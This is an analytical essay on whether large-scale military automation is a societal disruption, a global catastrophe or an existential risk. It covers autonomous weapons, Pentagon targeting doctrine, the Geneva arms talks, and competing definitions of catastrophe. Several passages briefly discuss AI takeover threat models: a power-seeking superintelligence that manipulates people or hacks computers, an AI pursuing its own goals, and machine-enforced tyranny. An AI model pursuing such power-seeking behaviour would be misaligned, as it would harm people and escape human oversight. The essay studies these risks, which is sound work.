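# Is large-scale military automation a catastrophic or extinction-level risk, or only a societal disruption?

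## Military automation and how far it has gone

Military automation is the use of machines to do work that people in armed forces would otherwise do, including operating weapons, target selection, planning, command and supply. It predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Militaries in the Second World War used torpedoes that steered toward the sound of a ship. In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States planned its logistics with a program called DART, and its defence research agency, DARPA, claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes both cases.

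Machines now play a larger role in decisions to kill, and people who study the dangers disagree about where this leads. Some expect serious damage to law, politics and peace, from which humanity would recover. Others think it could contribute to a catastrophe that kills millions, or even to human extinction. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since "military AI" can mean logistics planning software or a bomb that selects its own target.

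### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and software that advises

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The clearest example is the close-in weapon system, a cannon that shoots down missiles in the last moments before they reach a ship. Dozens of countries have had fully autonomous versions at sea for years, as Maas and colleagues note.

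A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a person still decides whether to attack. With the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, a crew on the ground flies the aircraft over a satellite link and fires its missiles.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who formally decides. The software does not fire weapons itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to help commanders with battle management and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The network is meant to scan military intelligence continuously and offer options. The Pentagon says the network will not select or attack targets itself.

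These distinctions are less firm than they look. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, since it can run on a radar and a few fixed rules. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is compatible with the autonomous guns on warships only if the guns don't count as AI. Landmines are also hard to classify. They attack without further human action, and some people count them as a crude autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

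### How much a human still decides

Weapons vary in how much control people have over their attacks. With some, a person approves every strike, which armed forces call having a "human in the loop". With others, the machine starts the attack while a person watches and can stop it. With the most automated, nobody watches, or nobody could react in time to stop the attack.

Human approval of a strike does not guarantee that anyone has judged whether it is right. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post by Bogosian, describes how artillery fire worked in the unit where he served. An observer requests fire on a position, a separate centre checks the coordinates for the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops, and the gun crew fires at the angle it receives. No single person weighs whether the killing is right. Bogosian concludes that replacing soldiers with machines changes less, morally,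 than people suppose. One can accept his description but not his conclusion, because each of those people can still notice that something looks wrong and refuse. Decision-support systems can also make human approval a formality, when an officer must approve targets faster than he can check them.

Better radio jamming strengthens the case for autonomy, Turchin argues in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy blocks its signal, while an autonomous drone can finish the attack alone. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a 2020 essay from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, conceded that small drones under human control could provide most of the military advantages of autonomous ones, except in the "rare circumstances" of a blocked signal.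 Those circumstances would not be rare in a war between two well-equipped armies, though they may be in strikes on opponents who have no jammers.

The need for speed also favours automation. Ship defence became autonomous early because a crew under missile attack has no time to discuss each shot. When both sides have fast machines, the same pressure spreads to other kinds of fighting, because a side that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute essay predicts that this competition will end with weapons reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene.

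American planners now give the same reason. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. The document describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter about the future, and the doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". They show which way American forces expect to go, but they are not evidence that those forces already fight this way.

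### What armed forces automate

What a military machine is used for matters as much as the degree of human control over it, and arguments about catastrophe often go wrong by shifting from one use to another.

Weapons that attack people cause the most alarm, because they can strike civilians as well as soldiers, and a small number of operators could in principle kill a large number of victims. The Future of Life Institute essay treats weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases as much less worrying, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate and the damage falls on the enemy's military. Other weapons attack only machines, such as incoming missiles. The essay describes automated defences on ships as uncontroversial, but it makes an exception for very effective defences against ballistic missiles, because they could upset a nuclear balance that depends on each side being able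 to destroy the other. These categories are useful, but the weapons and targets in them will change. If weapons against crewed vehicles work well, armies will switch to vehicles without crews. A drone swarm (many drones that coordinate as one force) might also switch from one type of target to another quite quickly.

Systems for target selection and command affect every weapon that a force owns. Maas and colleagues list planning, intelligence analysis, cyber defence, early warning of attack and the command of nuclear weapons among the uses that militaries pursue. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thought that most military algorithms would be used in logistics and training rather than on the battlefield. That view was reasonable in the early 2020s, but the targeting network announced in June 2026 makes it look dated, at least for the United States.

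In a fully automated army, machines would do the commanding, supplying and repairing as well as the fighting, so a leader could wage war with almost no soldiers. No such army exists. How far away it is matters because the arguments about permanent tyranny and about AI seizing power rely heavily on the possibility of such an army.

History gives some reason to expect military automation to advance slowly. A comment on Bogosian's post points out that in the seventy years after 1945, tank crews shrank from six to four and destroyer crews from about 350 to 250. Inventors had a guided flying bomb in the First World War, but air forces were still dropping unguided bombs in Vietnam and later. Maas and colleagues add that armed forces resist new ways of working, are bad at buying from technology companies, and lose enthusiasm when early systems fail in public. The crew figures probably understate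 today's pace, though, because they miss the possibility of replacing the tank itself with a cheap drone.

The American military's organisation is changing too. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Even with such a command, the military would still be far from operating without soldiers.

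### Use in combat by late 2026

The evidence for automation is firmest for defensive systems. Nobody seriously disputes that ship guns that shoot down missiles choose their own targets. In a 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen counted 49 deployed systems that could attack without human intervention. That figure is still cited, but it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and is no guide to 2026.

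Offensive use against people is much harder to establish. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported an attack in Libya that news coverage called the first by autonomous drones. *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (newstes.ru, 2021), drawing on Reuters, said the report gave the arms talks new urgency. By November 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" in conflict zones but not widely deployed, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press), citing Reuters, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with autonomous functions have caused concern.

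This is not a confirmed list of autonomous attacks. Anews reports that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a given attack. One reason is that many drones can fly with or without an operator's approval, so an investigator who finds the wreckage can identify the model but will often struggle to tell which mode it was in. Armies also have reasons to exaggerate autonomy or deny it. The cautious reading is that some autonomous attacks on people have probably happened, that they were a small share of the drone attacks in these wars, and that outsiders can't say how small.

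### American policy and the talks in Geneva

American policy allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. As of June 2026, it required reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (the latter attack only targets that an operator has chosen) to check that their design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, describes the review requirement. "Appropriate" is a broad term, so a commander who decides to switch on a ship's gun has arguably exercised judgment over everything that it then shoots.

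A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the start of September, to update the policy. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, while asking that their systems be reliable and controllable.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference they agreed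 only to keep talking. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a new treaty.

At the next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states went somewhat further. They gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of that year. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest.

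In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and about 100 wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to the Greek report in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The report also mentions observers and former officers who think states should prepare to negotiate outside the existing UN framework. That would get around the veto, but the leading makers of these weapons probably wouldn't sign the resulting treaty.

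### How the question arose

Most of this diplomacy concerns protecting civilians and deciding who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. The claim that autonomous weapons might threaten humanity as a whole reached a wide audience in November 2017, when the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, a drone of about 100 grams recognises a particular person, flies to his head and sets off a small explosive charge. Terrorists later send a swarm of these drones against students on a university campus. The film drew millions of views and was shown at the Geneva talks the same month.

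Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, thought the film's scenario implausible and called the film "very much science fiction" in a 2017 reply excerpted by the think tank CNAS. Russell and three co-authors answered that states might well want large drone armies, that drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could get hold of them.

The other criticism came from people already worried about AI, who thought the real danger was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and that killer drones were a distraction from it. Turchin attributes this view to Bogosian, which isn't quite right. Bogosian's post never uses the word and seems to predate the film, since it answers an appeal for a ban that Elon Musk and more than a hundred experts had sent to the United Nations in August 2017. But the post does supply the reasoning behind the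 view. It argues that a superintelligent system seeking power could manipulate people, hack computers, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so keeping autonomous weapons out of its reach would benefit humanity very little.

That reasoning depends on an assumption about when superintelligence will arrive. Drones hardly matter if it comes first, but cheap, capable drones might do great harm if they arrive long before it. Turchin therefore includes a delay in advanced AI among his conditions for autonomous weapons becoming a global catastrophic risk.

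In 2020 the Future of Life Institute had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, did not think autonomous weapons were important. It published an essay that year giving three reasons why they are. Agreeing on limits for these weapons would be practice for governing more powerful AI, some of the weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and they could make war between great powers more likely, including nuclear war. Only the second reason requires autonomous weapons to do the killing themselves. In the nuclear scenario they help start the war, but nuclear weapons cause most of the deaths.

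## How disruption, global catastrophe and extinction are told apart

Someone who calls autonomous weapons "an existential risk" may mean that they could kill everybody, or only that they could help start a war that might. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds that the literature uses "risk" to mean an unwanted event, the event's cause, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the damage. Similarly, some authors use "catastrophe" for a million deaths and others for the end of civilisation, so two people can agree about what automated armies would do and still disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

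Outcomes differ in how many people die and where, and in whether humanity can recover. A societal disruption is serious harm to institutions, rights or peace that falls short of a global catastrophe and leaves humanity able to recover. Its upper limit therefore depends on the threshold for a global catastrophe. Speed and causal role describe how an outcome comes about, and they affect which policies look useful more than how bad the outcome is.

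### Deaths and reach

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, would be too small to count. One that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would count, even if some region of the world escaped it. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately set no precise cut-off between these levels because they see no need for one yet. Most major wars fall in that undefined range.

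That vagueness does little harm in a book about many different dangers, because the largest of them would be global catastrophes by anyone's definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic want societies to compare asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, so that attention doesn't go only to whichever danger is in the news. But readers tend to treat the figures as more exact than they are. Baum's (2009) review gives the book's definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damages or more, which turns the top of a vague range into a threshold.

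Maas and colleagues chose a working threshold because projected deaths from military AI can fall in the vague part of the range, at hundreds of thousands or a few million, with no clear reason to expect more. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They describe this as the middle of Bostrom and Cirkovic's range and concede that any threshold is open to challenge.

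The requirement that the events be directly connected keeps road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year across every region, from counting as a permanent global catastrophe. But it is hard to apply to a cheap weapon that many armies use. Suppose autonomous drones spread to twenty civil wars on three continents and kill two million people in five years. The wars share a technology, but none of them causes another. Whether this is a global catastrophe depends on whether a common supply of weapons counts as a direct connection.

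A threshold of one million deaths alone would include many past wars. The Korean War and the Vietnam War both passed it, and few people would call either a global catastrophe. The condition about several regions excludes such wars, but it also excludes much larger disasters. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of historical global catastrophes with more than 10 million deaths includes the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both of which happened within China. The rebellion, which ran from 1851 to 1864, may also have lasted too long to count as "several years".

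Turchin sets a much stricter geographical condition. He says a weapon is a global catastrophic risk only if it can cover almost all of the Earth's surface and kill people effectively there. This suits his subject, whether drone swarms could kill everyone, because a population on a remote island could be enough to prevent extinction. But it is too strict as a general test, because a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people without any warheads landing in South America.

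Some forecasting studies use a share of the population instead, and count an event as a catastrophe only if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. A share makes events in different centuries comparable, whereas a fixed number of deaths becomes easier to reach as the population grows. However, this threshold excludes the Second World War, which killed around 3% of the people then alive. Differing definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. If one person gives a 5% chance that automated weapons cause a catastrophe and another gives 0.1%, they may not disagree, because the first may be thinking of a million deaths and the second of 800 million.

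Turchin and Denkenberger use the term most strictly. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they limit catastrophic outcomes to human extinction or the end of civilisation. In his paper on drones, Turchin writes that swarms which cut the world's population to a tenth would cause a global catastrophe that humanity could survive. The two usages agree only if losing nine people in ten ends civilisation, which is plausible but not true by definition.

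Investigators can usually agree on a rough death toll after the event, but death tolls are a poor measure of harms done through power instead of killing. Bostrom and Cirkovic recognize this, since they name "worldwide tyrannies" among their candidates for global catastrophe. Their figure for economic loss doesn't help much either, because a tyranny could run a productive economy.

### Whether humanity can recover

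Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risk as the threat of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Kasirzadeh adopts a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers extinction and an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Under both definitions, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe, even if the dystopia kills no one.

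Bostrom defines existential risk by grading risks on two scales, scope and severity. Scope is the number of people affected, from one person, through a local group and the whole living population, to nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable, through endurable, to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is crushing and affects nearly all future generations. A war that kills a billion people is crushing for its victims and global in scope, but it is not an existential risk if the survivors' descendants live normal lives.

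The reason for drawing the line there comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much larger, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the human history that could happen in that time. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives about a hundred years, there would be 10^16 lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million lives on average.

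This arithmetic assumes that the life of a person who might never exist counts as much as the life of someone alive now. Bostrom states this assumption openly, but many people reject it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that it is less clear how bad extinction is if what matters is mainly benefits and harms to particular people. She adds that people who don't think early extinction enormously bad will probably still want a word for the worst outcomes, and would probably include a permanent totalitarian takeover enabled by technology. The category is therefore useful even to someone who rejects Bostrom's sum, because a permanent tyranny would harm real people in every generation.

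A world tyranny can fit into Bostrom's scheme in two places. If the regime blocks further technology for good, he classes it as permanent stagnation, along with collapses that humanity never recovers from. If the regime develops very advanced technology but uses it badly, he calls the result flawed realisation, where humanity achieves only a small part of the value that was possible. Whether humanity has stagnated is a factual question, at least in principle, but calling a future "flawed" requires a judgment about what a good future would be, so Bostrom accepts that his concept is partly evaluative.

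#### How bad, and how permanent

Greaves turns the idea into a test. Take the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average over the ways things could go, weighted by how probable each one is. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than some large fraction, α, of what immediate and painless extinction would remove:

value before − value after the event > α × (value before − value after extinction)

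She says that one might set α at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice affects which events count as existential catastrophes. In an invented example, the future is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if humanity dies out. A machine-enforced world tyranny takes over. If it lasts, the future is worth 20, but there is a 30% chance that people soon overthrow it and recover everything. The expected value after the takeover is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, so the takeover has removed 56% of the total. That makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. With α at 90%, even a tyranny with no chance of overthrow wouldn't count, because it removes only 80%.

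If a war kills a billion people and there is a 5% chance that civilisation never returns, with nothing of value left in that case, the expected loss under the same test is 5%. That is far below either threshold, even though the war would be the worst thing that has ever happened.

Using probabilities also addresses the criterion's main practical weakness, which is that nobody living through a tyranny can know that it is permanent. If "existential catastrophe" meant only that the value is in fact lost in the end, nobody could tell whether one had happened until the end of history. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has achieved lock-in, meaning that it can sustain itself indefinitely against attempts to change it. AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this, so a resistance forms and, given its evidence, reasonably keeps hoping. Greaves thinks the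 catastrophe happened at the takeover, even if people discover the truth only later. If she is right, an automated army could take a society past the point of no return while most people noticed only a change of government.

Writers also disagree about what "humanity" means. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so he would not automatically count the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being as an existential catastrophe. It would depend on whether the successors had lives worth caring about. Greaves takes much the same view. This definition would seem odd to most people who worry about being killed by robots, and Kasirzadeh keeps to "humanity" in the sense used in most of the debate about AI.

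The other dispute is over how to classify the destruction of a group. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom should have built genocide into his philosophy. It argues that those who commit genocide try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, and that this permanently constrains humanity's potential. On Bostrom's scales, genocide is crushing in severity but local in scope, because it strikes a distinct group. The objection succeeds only if the loss of one people drastically reduces what the whole species can become, which is hard to establish. It does reveal a drawback of the criterion, though, because a genocide can permanently destroy a people and still not meet it if humanity as a whole can recover. Weapons that select victims by appearance could make genocide easier to carry out.

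### Sudden and gradual paths

Discussions of existential risk usually imagine one event that happens at a specific time. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" to mean a "single decisive event" rather than a series of setbacks that add up. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently cripples it.

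She also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The mechanism comes from the study of complex systems. A failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it, and they pass it on or send it back stronger. Past some threshold, a small disturbance is enough to make all of them collapse. She names the economy, politics and the military as three systems linked in this way. Her example scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and the loss of rights.

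In a military version, cheap drones could make small wars more frequent, the wars could wreck arms agreements, and officers could hand more decisions to software because they expect the other side to do the same. None of this would be a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above, but a border incident that diplomats would once have settled could then become a nuclear war.

But disruptions also provoke repairs. States agreed the Geneva Conventions of 1949, for example, because of what had happened in the Second World War. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and her diagram of the gradual path zigzags, but she draws the overall trend as growing fragility. Her argument depends on damage accumulating faster than societies can repair it, and she leaves the question of where the critical threshold lies to other work. Until someone can measure fragility, almost any bad news about drones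 or period of calm will seem to fit the hypothesis.

Whether a catastrophe is sudden also matters less than it first seems, because people can date the same disaster differently. If military automation leads to nuclear war, a general might date the disaster from the first missile and a historian from the collapse of arms agreements decades earlier. The choice between these descriptions does affect policy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, said in 2023 that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, because hers were not "existentially serious". By that distinction, the arms talks in Geneva, which focus on civilians and accountability, would address concerns closer to Gebru's. On the accumulative view, the distinction is a mistake because reducing ordinary harms could also reduce the chance of a final collapse.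 But that follows only for harms that weaken the system, and nobody has shown which ones do.

Thresholds with a time limit are badly suited to slow decline. Maas and colleagues' window of minutes to several years works well for a war, but it could miss a decline that lasts forty years. Slow declines are still worth considering because, according to Bostrom and Cirkovic, much of the damage in many types of disaster comes from later effects on social order.

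### Causing a catastrophe and contributing to one

A catastrophe, whether sudden or slow, has many causes, and people disagree about which of them to call risks. Maas and colleagues distinguish military AI systems that might be global catastrophic risks "in their own right" from those that contribute to some other military catastrophe. A drone swarm that kills a million people would be a risk in its own right, while a targeting program that leads a general to misjudge an attack would be a contributor.

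The term "existential catastrophe" would be useless if it covered everything that causes one. Greaves imagines helping someone across a road, which changes who meets whom and who gets born, and so leads to a permanent world tyranny a century later. She finds it odd to call the good deed an existential catastrophe, and considers counting only effects that are predictable, or that would still follow if the details were slightly different. Many scenarios in which machines start wars would probably fail that test. Suppose an autonomous boat sinks a warship during a crisis and a war follows. If the two sides were so close to fighting that any incident would have started the war, the boat only triggered a war that would have happened without it.

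Ord's idea of a risk factor deals with this directly. A risk factor causes no catastrophe by itself, but it raises the probability of one or makes it more severe. Ord measures its importance by how much the total existential risk would fall if the factor were gone:

contribution = total existential risk now − total existential risk without the factor

In 2013, Bostrom called estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical among people who had examined the issue, but warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. If the total is 10%, and would be 9% if armed forces had automated nothing, then military automation adds one percentage point. It would matter as much as a new weapon with a 1% chance of killing everyone, even if no autonomous weapon ever killed a large number of people.

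Under this measure, a contributing cause can count as much as a direct one, which suits military automation well. But the measure also has awkward properties that are easy to miss.

The contributions of different risk factors can't simply be added together, because they can sum to more than the total risk. Suppose the whole of that percentage point comes from wars that need both a crisis between great powers and automated forces that make the crisis escalate. Ending either such crises or automation would remove the whole point, so each factor contributes one point. The contributions then sum to two points, although there was only one point of risk to remove.

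It also matters what "without the factor" means, because nobody is proposing to remove every machine from every army, and some machines may lower the risk. Turchin suggests that military robots could help to track terrorists working on biological weapons in remote places. If that works, those robots would reduce the risk, and a single figure for all military automation would hide which systems are worth banning or keeping. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a program that advises on nuclear launch should therefore have separate estimates.

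Both terms in the subtraction are rough estimates, so a difference of one percentage point between them could easily come from error. The sign of the result and the reasons for it are often more useful than its size.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) sort contributing causes into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, without putting a percentage on each. A hazard threatens harm, a vulnerability lets the harm happen, and an exposure is where the two meet. In a nuclear crisis, the arsenals would be the hazard, a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles would be a vulnerability, and the number of weapons whose launch depends on its warnings would be an exposure. They think vulnerabilities and exposures may contribute most when a complex system such as civilisation collapses. An analysis limited to new weapons with huge death tolls would miss these causes.

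### Five outcomes under five definitions

The table starts with the thresholds from Bostrom and Cirkovic and from Maas and colleagues, followed by the loss of a tenth of humanity, existential catastrophe and extinction. It leaves out speed and causal role because neither changes what ultimately happens to people.

| Outcome | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion; smaller events vague | 1 million deaths in several regions within several years | A tenth of humanity dies | Existential catastrophe | Extinction |
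|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm kills 100,000 people in one city | Unclear, probably no | No | No | No | No |
| A regional war kills two million | Unclear | No, if the deaths are in one region | No | No | No |
| A world war kills a billion, and humanity later recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machines enforce a lasting world tyranny, with few deaths | Not by deaths; yes if the wider harm counts | No | No | Yes, if permanent and bad enough | No |
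| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The death of everyone is the only outcome that all the definitions classify the same way, and even that classification depends on the usual assumption that no worthwhile successors replace humanity.

Of the other cases, the swarm attack is the closest to settled. Its death toll falls within Bostrom and Cirkovic's vague range, but the attack isn't global in scale, so they would probably not count it as a global catastrophe unless the economic damage spread around the world. By elimination, it is a societal disruption. That label sounds mild for the murder of 100,000 people, but it reflects only the threat to humanity as a whole, not how wrong the attack was or whether governments should ban the weapon.

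Whether the regional war counts as a global catastrophe depends on details that have little to do with the amount of suffering. Maas and colleagues would count it if half of the two million deaths occurred on other continents as part of the same conflict. Without their condition about regions, the war would already count. It would also meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition if it cost the world economy 10 trillion dollars, which a war around a major shipping route or a centre of chip production might do.

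The ranking of the last two cases before extinction depends on the criterion. A world war that kills a billion people is far worse than a tyranny that kills few, if they are compared by number of deaths. If they are compared by permanence, the tyranny can be worse, because it can be an existential catastrophe, while a war from which humanity recovers cannot. Disruption, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe therefore don't form a single scale, since a permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe without ever passing a threshold based on deaths.

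A political change that is permanent and bad enough is an existential catastrophe by definition, however few people die. Someone who says that military automation threatens "only a societal disruption" may well be right that the harm would come through politics, with armies that obey one leader and citizens who can no longer resist, rather than through mass killing. But to defend the claim, they would also have to show that the tyranny would end or that life under it would be tolerable. Whether automated forces could make such a regime last is a factual question that can't be settled by definition. Whether a war that kills a billion people is an existential catastrophe also depends on a factual question, which is whether the survivors rebuild.

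The hardest case to classify is a worldwide tyranny that lasts two hundred years, kills relatively few people and then falls. It isn't an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers, and it isn't a global catastrophe under any definition that counts only deaths. The remaining label, "societal disruption", is too weak for eight generations of dictatorship. This is a good reason to keep Bostrom and Cirkovic's looser definition of a global catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being, even though it is vague.

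## The case that automated killing threatens society but not human survival

Many people expect autonomous weapons to do serious harm but not to endanger the human species. They think the weapons will damage law, politics and peace, and that humanity will live with the damage as it has lived with landmines and car bombs. Their claim covers only the deaths that machines could cause directly, and leaves aside any nuclear war or tyranny that machines might help bring about.

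At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Each weapon kills a limited number of people, and the weapons neither spread from victim to victim nor build copies of themselves. Killing more people takes more weapons.
2. The states and groups that use them want something limited, such as territory or the removal of an enemy. They have no reason to kill everyone.
3. Range, weather and supply confine the weapons to places that their users can reach and keep stocked.
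4. People under attack take shelter, and their defences improve as the attacks go on.
5. A machine that killed billions would have to carry something else, such as a nuclear warhead or a pathogen, and the deaths would be due to that other weapon.

If all five hold, automated killing won't cause extinction by itself and is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. The expected harm is societal disruption.

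### Extinction is easier to rule out than a million deaths

The limit on numbers is a strong barrier to extinction. One person infected with a new virus can start an epidemic, but a drone with a small explosive charge can be used only once and kills one person or a few. Killing everyone this way would take billions of successful attacks. The limit is a much weaker barrier to a global catastrophe, for which Maas and colleagues use a threshold of a million deaths, because a large industrial state could build millions of small drones. They concede that motivated states could increase production, and their doubts about a global catastrophe concern industrial and political conditions in the near future.

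In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) argue that autonomy only increases the distance between the soldier and the target, as the bow and the musket did, whereas gunpowder and nuclear arms greatly increased firepower. They were responding to a 2015 open letter, signed by more than 3,700 AI researchers, that repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

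That is true of a single weapon, but autonomy affects a whole army differently. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, notes that an army with twice as many guns also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate hundreds or even thousands of armed drones. Autonomy removes the limit set by the number of willing soldiers, though the number of weapons is still a limit.

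If the people who use automated weapons have limited aims, extinction is less likely, but they could still target a particular group or cause a global catastrophe. Nazi Germany did not aim to kill all humans, but it murdered about six million Jews in its attempt to exterminate the Jews of Europe. The argument also assumes that the users are humans with familiar motives. Exceptions would include an AI system pursuing its own goals and a cult that wanted everyone dead, though the cult would still run short of weapons.

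Limited range, bad weather and the need for supplies would hinder an automated force most when it pursued the last survivors. A force that had devastated every large city would still have to find people in mountain villages and on remote islands, and someone would have to keep replacing its losses. But more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, so an attacker could cause a global catastrophe without reaching the remote villages and islands.

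The war in Ukraine offers evidence both for and against the claim about defences. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief described both loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target to crash into, and defences against them, such as jamming, as critical to the war effort. But he also singled out Russia's Lancet, which tracks its target autonomously, as particularly difficult to stop. This suggests that weapons adapt as well as defences. Survivors can learn what works if they have months, but in a surprise attack they might have only hours, so adaptation is a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a very high death toll.

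The fifth premise is a rule for assigning causes. Maas and colleagues apply it when they remark that if drones carried deadlier weapons, those weapons would become the bottleneck. The rule makes sense for deciding what to control, since fissile material is harder to get than a drone, but it doesn't make anyone safer. If drones spread a pathogen over a city, the same people would die whether analysts classified it as a drone attack or a biological one. Maas and colleagues leave this case open because the death toll would depend on the pathogen. They also consider attacks on nuclear power plants and narrow shipping canals, but doubt that these need autonomous weapons and find it unclear whether they could kill a million people.

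As Maas and colleagues summarise Turchin's view, drones could become a global catastrophic risk only under four conditions. Advanced AI must arrive late, drones must become extremely cheap, defences must lag behind, and armed forces must accept swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. Even then, he thinks swarms would be unlikely to become an existential risk. These conditions closely match the ways the argument's premises could fail, but all four could hold without anyone wanting to wipe out humanity. This helps explain why the argument is much safer as a claim about extinction than as a claim about global catastrophe.

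The argument that automated killing does not threaten human survival is strong as long as people build, supply and command the weapons. The argument that it will not cause a global catastrophe depends on production and defences staying roughly as they are, so it needs to specify the date to which it applies.

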